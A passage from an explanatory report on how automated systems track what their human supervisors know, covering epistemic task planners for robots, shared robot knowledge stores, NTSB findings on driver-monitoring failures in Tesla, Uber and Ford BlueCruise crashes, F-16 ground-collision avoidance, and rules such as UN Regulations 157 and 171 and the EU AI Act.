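With this method the robot announces one fact where a simpler robot would have announced three, but the method relies on the robot having the right plan. If she is planning a salad and the robot doesn't know, it has no reason to mention the knife. This is a greater problem in supervisory control than in a kitchen, because a supervisor needs some facts only in case something goes wrong. The MD-88 captain needed to know that his altitude capture had switched itself off, but none of his planned actions depended on whether it was armed. A system that told him only what his next planned step required could have left that out.

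### Predicting beliefs before acting

A robot has to anticipate a person's false beliefs to prevent them, rather than correct them as they arise. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) developed a planner that uses what a person will be able to observe as the task proceeds to decide whether and when her beliefs need correcting. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the approach to cases where the person is unsure what has happened. Its planner uses the robot's own model, the person's model, and the person's model of the robot.

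In the main example, a robot and a person have to put two cubes into boxes so that cubes from different tables end up in different boxes. A red cube lies on the main table beside two empty boxes, and a white cube lies on another table. While the person walks over to fetch the white cube, the robot puts the red one in box 1.

She knows that the robot may have acted, so she considers four situations possible: the red cube is still on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When she returns, she sees that the table and the hand are empty, so the cube must be in one of the boxes. If the boxes are transparent, she also sees which one holds it, so nobody needs to tell her. If they are opaque, she does not know where to put the white cube. The planner assumes that she will act only if her action is possible in every situation she cannot rule out, which is the Knowledge of Preconditions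 principle applied to a person.

The robot can then tell her that box 2 is empty, or wait for her to ask. If the main table held a second cube, the robot could also hold it until she returned and put it in box 1 while she watched. She would infer that the red cube was there too, because cubes from the same table belong together. The planner works out these possibilities before the task begins, so it can choose to delay an action until she can see it.

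An earlier planner from the same group made the robot speak as soon as the person returned. It modeled her as having an outdated belief that might lead her to put the white cube in box 1. The newer planner models her as uncertain and includes the possibility that she will ask. People ask only when they realize they don't know something. The pilots of flight 1951, for example, did not ask which altimeter the autothrottle was using. A robot can therefore safely wait for a question only if its partner really is uncertain, and Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that staying silent can sometimes do harm.

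Their planner also assumes that the person understands the robot's tasks and which actions it can take, so only her beliefs about the situation can be wrong. This assumption is generous for someone supervising a complicated machine.

Predicting beliefs takes a lot of computation. The number of situations the planner has to consider can grow as the number of choices the robot has at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps it can take unseen. With two cubes and up to two unseen actions, planning took about 9 seconds for transparent boxes and 14 for opaque ones. With three cubes and up to four unseen actions, it took 2.8 and 3.5 hours. Shekhar and colleagues accept that the method suits short, face-to-face tasks. Transparent boxes shorten planning as well as saving a message, because the person can see for herself.

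These experiments tested the planner without measuring the people it was meant to help. The Toulouse group tested an older framework with users and reported that the robot adapted to people who made their own choices, but Shekhar and colleagues say that study was not designed to test advanced reasoning about beliefs. They were evaluating the new planner when they wrote. The group's work continues, and a LAAS-CNRS publication list includes a June 2026 workshop paper by Gabriele Sartor and Alami on an epistemic planner that accounts for agents' expectations.

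Experiments with people can also measure how much a robot seems to understand. Angelopoulos, Hellou and Vinanzi ran a study with 110 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the robot's behaviour, to evaluate its "perceived Theory of Mind" and the effects on transparency and false beliefs. This perception matters because a person who thinks the machine knows what she has missed may not bother to ask. If she is wrong, she would be better off with a machine that seemed to understand less.

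### Robots that share one memory

Machines can keep track of each other far more easily than of people, because they can read each other's records. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested whether such tracking between two robots helps the person who supervises them. They drew on psychological research into shared mental models, the knowledge that team members have in common and use to anticipate one another.

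Their robots used a formal framework that the group had introduced earlier, which turns this idea into data that a program can store. It represents several kinds of facts:

- what each agent can do and perceive;
- what each agent knows, believes and is trying to achieve;
- who may give orders to whom;
- what each activity requires and what it brings about;
- which role each agent has in the team.

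Rules connect these facts. For example, if a superior proposes a goal to an agent that is available for it, the agent must accept. Another rule records that a robot with the goal of repairing something is now repairing it, so the other robot can take this into account.

The framework distinguishes a model that only the robots share from a broader one that also covers the person's beliefs. Sharing a model greatly reduces the robots' record-keeping. If ten robots each kept separate notes on what the other nine believed, one new fact would require ten entries for the fact and ninety for who believes it. A shared store needs one entry, because all the robots can access whatever is in it. Halpern and Moses had singled out this shared-memory case, in which every level of nested knowledge follows automatically.

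Each participant played an astronaut on a spacecraft in a virtual-reality room. The astronaut's main task was to mark on a map the landmarks that a rover announced once a minute. Tubes in the spacecraft's three wings also kept getting damaged, and the astronaut had to find each damaged tube and switch it off before one of two robots could repair it. The robots chose their own work but obeyed any spoken order, so the astronaut was a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

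The robots followed the same decision rules in both groups. In one group they shared one store of knowledge, and in the other each robot had its own. The robots could not talk to each other in either group, but the astronaut could tell one what the other was doing, for instance that Robot Two was moving to the Alpha wing, and the robot would add this to its knowledge. With enough effort from the astronaut, the robots with separate knowledge could therefore have behaved just like those that shared it.

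| Measure | Separate knowledge (13 people) | Shared knowledge (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% |
| How long the session lasted | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Damaged tubes that the team repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Orders that the robots understood | 50% | 50% |
| People who earned the performance bonus | 4 | 10 |

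The differences in accuracy, session length (longer is better) and tubes repaired were statistically significant, but the difference in repair time was not. Ratings of workload and situation awareness hardly differed. Gervits and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to put any saved effort into the main task.

Gervits and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to fewer wasted trips. A robot with nothing left to repair moves to the next wing that does not contain the other robot. The separate robots usually had outdated information about each other's position, so they were more likely to end up in the same wing, or to spend about 30 seconds travelling to one the other had just finished. The shared store also improved the answers the astronaut received. When she asked Robot Two which tubes were damaged, it included those Robot One had found.

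The sample was small, and the exclusions make the result harder to interpret. Of 36 participants, the researchers excluded two for technical problems and eight for failing to follow instructions, which they judged by a very short session or a score of zero on the map. Session length and map score are also the outcomes the experiment compares, and the paper does not report how many of the eight came from each group. The true benefit was larger than the table shows if most of the eight had robots with separate knowledge, and smaller if most had robots with shared knowledge.

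The experiment supports sharing facts, but it does not show that one machine needs to know what another knows. The robots' rule depends on where the other robot is, not on what it knows, so by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle each robot needs to know the other's position. The shared store also gave each robot nested knowledge, meaning knowledge of what the other knew, but no decision used it. A test of nested knowledge would need a rule such as "enter the wing only if the other robot knows that you are coming", and a condition in which the robots knew the facts but not whether the other robot knew them.

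The study provides even less evidence about whether automation needs to know what the operator knows, because the robots had no model of what the astronaut knew. When a robot reached a tube that was still on, it notified her without checking whether she already knew. Gervits and colleagues left modeling the human's mental states for future work and were exploring planners that would track what each team member believes.

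### When keeping track is worth the trouble

A machine that estimates what a person knows needs to do better than simpler designs. A simpler machine could announce everything, answer questions, ask the person what she knows, or make the fact visible so that no message is necessary. The experiment by Gervits and colleagues shows a weakness of designs that rely on the person to supply information. Participants could have kept the robots up to date by speaking to them, but generally did not because they were busy. Asking "do you know that the tube is still on?" would have interrupted the map task as much as announcing that the tube was still on.

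The choice between announcing and estimating depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a needless message does one unit of harm and failing to correct a harmful false belief does *L* units. If the machine estimates a probability *q* that the person lacks the fact, announcing it does 1 − *q* units of harm on average and staying silent does *qL*. Silence is better only if *q* is less than 1/(1 + *L*).

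In the kitchen, where a mistake delays dinner, *L* might be 4. The robot should then stay silent whenever it is more than 80 per cent sure that the person knows. If an estimate of "she knows" is right 94 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.24 units for silence and 0.94 for an announcement, so keeping track of what she knows avoids many unnecessary announcements. For a warning in a cockpit, *L* might be 99 or much more. With the same estimate, the expected loss from silence would be at least 5.94 units, against 0.94 for an announcement, so the machine should speak every time and its estimate of the pilot's beliefs makes no difference.

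This favours belief tracking in work like that of the Toulouse robots, which involves many small facts, most of which the person already knows, and where mistakes do little harm. For rare and dangerous facts, a machine that announces them regardless of its estimate of what the person knows is simpler and safer. That advantage shrinks if messages become so frequent that people stop listening, as some controllers feared would happen with TCAS advisories.

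A designer can also let the estimate of what the person knows add messages but never remove them. The machine announces every dangerous fact once, and repeats it if the person was out of the room or facing the other way. An error in the estimate can then cause a needless repetition or a missing one, but it can't suppress the original warning. The estimate is also most dependable for this use, since a robot can infer fairly reliably that someone behind a closed door did not see a light, but much less reliably that someone in front of the light took it in.

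## Systems in use and their rules: estimating whether the operator is aware

Many new cars have partial automation, or Level 2, which steers and controls speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. The driver is then a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, often with nothing to do for long stretches. Sensors check whether she is still attending to the road. If she does not seem to be, the car warns her and may eventually slow down.

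### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What the car can tell from it | A driver whom it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel | Something is turning the wheel slightly | One who has hung a weight on the wheel, or who holds it too lightly to register |
| Direction of the eyes or head | Her eyes point towards the windscreen | One who is reading a phone held in front of it |
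| Eyelids | Her eyes are open | One who is drunk or daydreaming |
| Button or pedal | She has pressed it | One who presses it out of habit or by mistake |

Each signal describes the driver's body, and she can produce any of them without knowing what she needs to know. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), which the NTSB cites in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), shows this. In the study, 76 people supervised a reliable but imperfect automated car on a test track for half an hour, while reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the automation did not respond to a car or a bag in their path, and 21 of the drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it.

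Those drivers could see the object but expected the car to deal with it. They did not know that the car had missed it. No driver-monitoring system can check whether a driver knows this at the time, because the car would first have to detect the object itself. As in the lane-closure model, a car can determine that its driver is aware of something only if it has that information too. For hazards it has not detected, it can only look for general signs that the driver would probably notice them.

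### What the cars recorded about their drivers

The NTSB has investigated several crashes of Level 2 cars since 2016, and in each it found that the driver was inattentive because of overreliance on the automation. In the first, a Tesla struck a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida. Tesla's Autopilot estimated the driver's engagement from steering torque. During the trip it was on for 37 minutes but detected torque for a total of only 25 seconds, so for about 99 per cent of that time it drove without any sign from the wheel that someone was supervising it.

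On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An experimental system drove the car, and Uber employed an operator to watch it and intervene. The car did not estimate whether the operator was aware. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the system's data and a camera facing the operator.

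| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discards her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
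| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Still driving | Begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause out of concern about false alarms. During the pause, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. The design therefore relied on the operator always being attentive. She was streaming a television programme, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. Uber's camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

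The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Even so, she would have faced a difficult judgement. Uber expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something, and nothing told her that it was misclassifying the pedestrian. She could have waited to see whether the car would brake when the system depended on her to intervene.

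After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

Two crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The car warns the driver after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a 0.2-second glance back resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds would see the road about 4 per cent of the time and never get a warning.

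On 24 February 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was using the navigation screen to find a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, the camera system recorded him looking at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. It classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in those seconds. The car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver.

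The San Antonio driver also did not know that, above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford made this choice to prevent needless braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but does not mention this limit. As with the autothrottle at Amsterdam, a person could not have worked out the limit from the display.

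Eight days later in Philadelphia, another BlueCruise car hit two stopped vehicles at 72 miles per hour where the limit was 45, killing two people. The driver was impaired by alcohol, and the camera system was not designed to detect impairment. It recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. A still image shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

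Investigators tested this by seating a man in the same position in an identical car. When he looked at a phone held on top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the phone raised his line of sight just enough for the system to classify him as looking through the windscreen. The camera pointed at his face from below and could not see the phone. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

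Each car's estimate of its driver's state was thus wrong, and the Philadelphia car's estimate of the road was wrong too. That car recorded no vehicle ahead between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact. It then detected a stationary vehicle, but with confidence 0 on a scale where automatic braking required 5. Having both errors at once is dangerous because the estimate of the driver is the safeguard against errors about the road.

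### How attention changes on ordinary trips

Crashes show that a monitor can be wrong, but not how often. *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (Mueller et al., 2025) reports on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the cars gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every 3.2 miles. In about half of those warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

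Those warnings were wrong about the drivers' hands but not necessarily about their attention, since someone with a hand on the wheel may be looking at a phone. Most drivers silenced the warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. A nudge shows that the driver heard the warning, but it is much weaker evidence that she looked at the road.

The NTSB cites several road studies in which drivers did more unrelated things, such as handling phones and screens, and looked away for longer when the automation was on. In one of these studies, drivers did this considerably more with later versions of a manufacturer's system, which could steer for longer without help, than with earlier ones. Better automation can therefore lead to worse supervision, which is a problem because the better system still sometimes fails.

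Drivers' beliefs also depend on the design. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more unrelated things while driving.

Takeovers go better when the car announces them. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. On the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands back on the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and both times it detected them within two seconds. These are only three cases, and they don't show whether the drivers understood the traffic. The automation had detected the events behind these alerts, but in the moments that led to the crashes, it gave no alert or gave one only a fifth of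 a second before impact.

### Waiting until an aware pilot would have acted

Another approach is to infer what a person knows from what she has failed to do. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

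The system's developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Because of the second aim, the system waits until a pilot who saw the danger would already have begun to recover. The developers set this timing partly from flight tests in which pilots judged whether recoveries came too early. In May 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive while his instructor was shouting at him to recover.

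In the formal sense, the system knows something about the pilot from the flight path alone. Suppose that every pilot who is aware of the ground and able to act pulls up before a certain moment. In every possible run where the aircraft is still descending after that moment, the pilot is unaware or unable to act. The system therefore knows this without a camera, a torque sensor or a guess about the pilot's state of mind.

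The inference depends on the assumption about how aware pilots behave. A pilot who deliberately flies lower than usual would violate this assumption, so pilots can override the system or switch it off. It is unusually safe here because hardly any pilots want to hit the ground and the map shows accurately where the ground is. The method also works only if the machine can start a recovery later than the pilot and still succeed. An automatic recovery can, because it has no human reaction delay and always pulls hard.

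### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars resembles this system, but it cannot always wait as long. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* covers a distance of *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so it has to begin braking when the obstacle is *v*/2*a* seconds away at its current speed. An attentive driver can also swerve, and the time this takes hardly depends on speed. To move two metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of 0.4 g takes about one second. With braking at 0.9 g on a dry road, the comparison looks like this:

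| Speed | Latest time to brake and stop | Latest time to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.8 seconds before impact | 1 second |
| 45 mph | 1.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 75 mph | 1.9 seconds | 1 second |

At 30 miles per hour, automatic braking can still stop the car if it waits until the driver has no time left to swerve. Below about 40, it can therefore work like the fighter's system. At 75, to stop in time, it would have to start braking almost a second before the driver's last chance to swerve. If it waited until then, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 50. Drivers do swerve at the last moment. In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford avoided the stopped Honda with a quick lane change, and in Philadelphia the car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles and then hit the barriers.

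At the speed of the Tempe crash, automatic braking could have waited for the driver to act with almost no added risk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car avoided the collision or greatly reduced its speed.

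The other difference between the two systems is that obstacles on a road are not on a map. Ford told investigators it would not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A US standard issued in 2024 covers such situations, and the NTSB describes it as forthcoming. Even a perfect braking system of this kind would remove the need to judge the driver's awareness only for obstacles in front of the car, not for a faulty lane marking or a closed road.

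### What the rules require in each direction

The strictest requirement in road traffic that a vehicle monitor its driver is in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which many countries apply but the United States does not. It covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves on a motorway and let the driver do something else as long as she can take over when asked. The car must check that she is in her seat, has her belt fastened and is available. She counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs of it, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or an input to the controls, in the last 30 seconds.

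When the car asks her to take over, it may release control only after her hands are on the wheel and it has confirmed from her eyes or head that she is attentive. If she doesn't respond, it begins slowing to a stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The regulation thus uses hands and gaze in the same way as the acknowledgement in the lane-closure model. They have the same weakness, since a driver who looks ahead may not know why the car asked her to take over. The regulation limits the harm by keeping the car responsible for the driving until she takes over and by requiring a fallback that does not depend on her.

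UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which include Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both to judge whether she is engaged, and to escalate its warnings if she is not. The car must also show her what state the system is in, and the manufacturer must tell her the system's limits and not mislead her about them. The regulation does not require the car to verify that she understands those limits.

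The European Union has also required gaze-based distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety, sets stricter but voluntary conditions for its top ratings. The NTSB compared Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol with Ford's system.

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
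| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Classified as looking at the road | The car must detect it |

It is unclear whether the European rule would have helped in San Antonio. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the 4 seconds in the final record to two long glances that had triggered warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But the first glance began at least 5 seconds before its warning, so only its last second certainly falls within the 30. With at least 5 seconds from the second glance and the 4 in the final record, the certain minimum is 10 seconds, which reaches the rule's threshold only at impact.

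He would therefore have received a useful warning only if he had also looked away during the unrecorded intervals. That seems likely, but looking at the road for two seconds in any of them would have restarted the count. The stricter rule would have been more likely to catch the phone use in the Philadelphia case, provided the car could detect the phone.

The United States has no standard for driver monitoring. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

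Aviation guidance goes further towards sharing information in both directions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) distinguishes systems that assist a person from those that work with the person as a team. For teams, it calls for designers to give the system its own representation of the situation and the ability to support shared awareness. The system therefore needs some information about what the person is aware of, but the applicant chooses which information. The paper is guidance, not law, and has no test for whether awareness is shared.

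The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers only what operators need to know and be able to do. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand those limits, notice anomalies, override or stop the system, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires the system to determine whether they do any of this.

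The two articles do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, and the later one covers AI in products regulated by other EU laws. Even then, the articles will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own legislation. That legislation must take the Act's requirements into account. The person overseeing a power grid's AI will therefore have a right under Article 14 that a driver has only through rules such as Regulation No. 171.

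### Privacy, false alarms and responsibility

An employer or an insurer could also use a camera that watches a driver's face to monitor how she behaves. EU vehicle safety law therefore requires distraction systems to process their data within the car, keep no more than they need, give none to third parties and delete it immediately. This protects drivers, and a system can estimate a driver's attention without keeping a permanent record. But deletion also removes evidence that crash investigators may need. After the Ford crashes, investigators could establish how the systems had classified their drivers only from stored data.

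Ford's camera module keeps six seconds of data and one image, and only after a trigger such as a crash. Ford separately collects some driving data over the air. Drivers must consent to this when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can later withdraw consent without losing the feature. The NTSB wants a federal requirement to record driver alerts and the monitoring system's status, which would not require video of the driver.

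False alarms are difficult to remove because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and a monitor classifies her correctly 95 per cent of the time in either state. In 1,000 checks, it will give on average 47.5 justified warnings and 47.5 false ones. A driver who learns that half the warnings are wrong may stop taking them seriously.

This gives manufacturers a reason to set generous limits like Ford's, but some false alarms do more harm than others. Needless emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash, while a needless chime is only annoying. A system can therefore warn on weak evidence and brake only on strong evidence. Uber's design withheld both for a second, and withholding the warning was much harder to justify than withholding the braking.

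The objection about responsibility is that driver monitoring lets manufacturers sell a car that drives itself most of the time and blame the driver for what happens the rest of the time. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that after the 2026 hearing, a Ford spokesperson pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and listed faults in Ford's design or the limits of its system as contributing factors. In Tempe, prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

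There is a fair argument for holding these drivers responsible. A Therac-25 operator could not have detected the lost edit from her screen, but these drivers could have seen the stopped cars through the windscreen and chose to look elsewhere. Drivers can also blame the automation for crashes they caused. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), federal investigators found that the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

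The reply is that drivers predictably fail to meet this demand. Decades of research, reviewed in both NTSB investigations, show that people are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. According to Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve safety*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy objected that manufacturers also encourage the wrong expectation. She showed a Ford advertisement in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Vice chair Michael Graham said that drivers learn about the systems' difficulty with stationary objects only from a manual that many never read in full.

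A manufacturer can also reduce the need to estimate the driver's attention by giving her something to do. Some systems share the steering with her and keep to the lane less precisely, and research that the NTSB cites found that this improves engagement. The driver notices the imperfections, so she is less inclined to rely on the car. This works only while her hands are on the wheel, so hands-free systems cannot use it.
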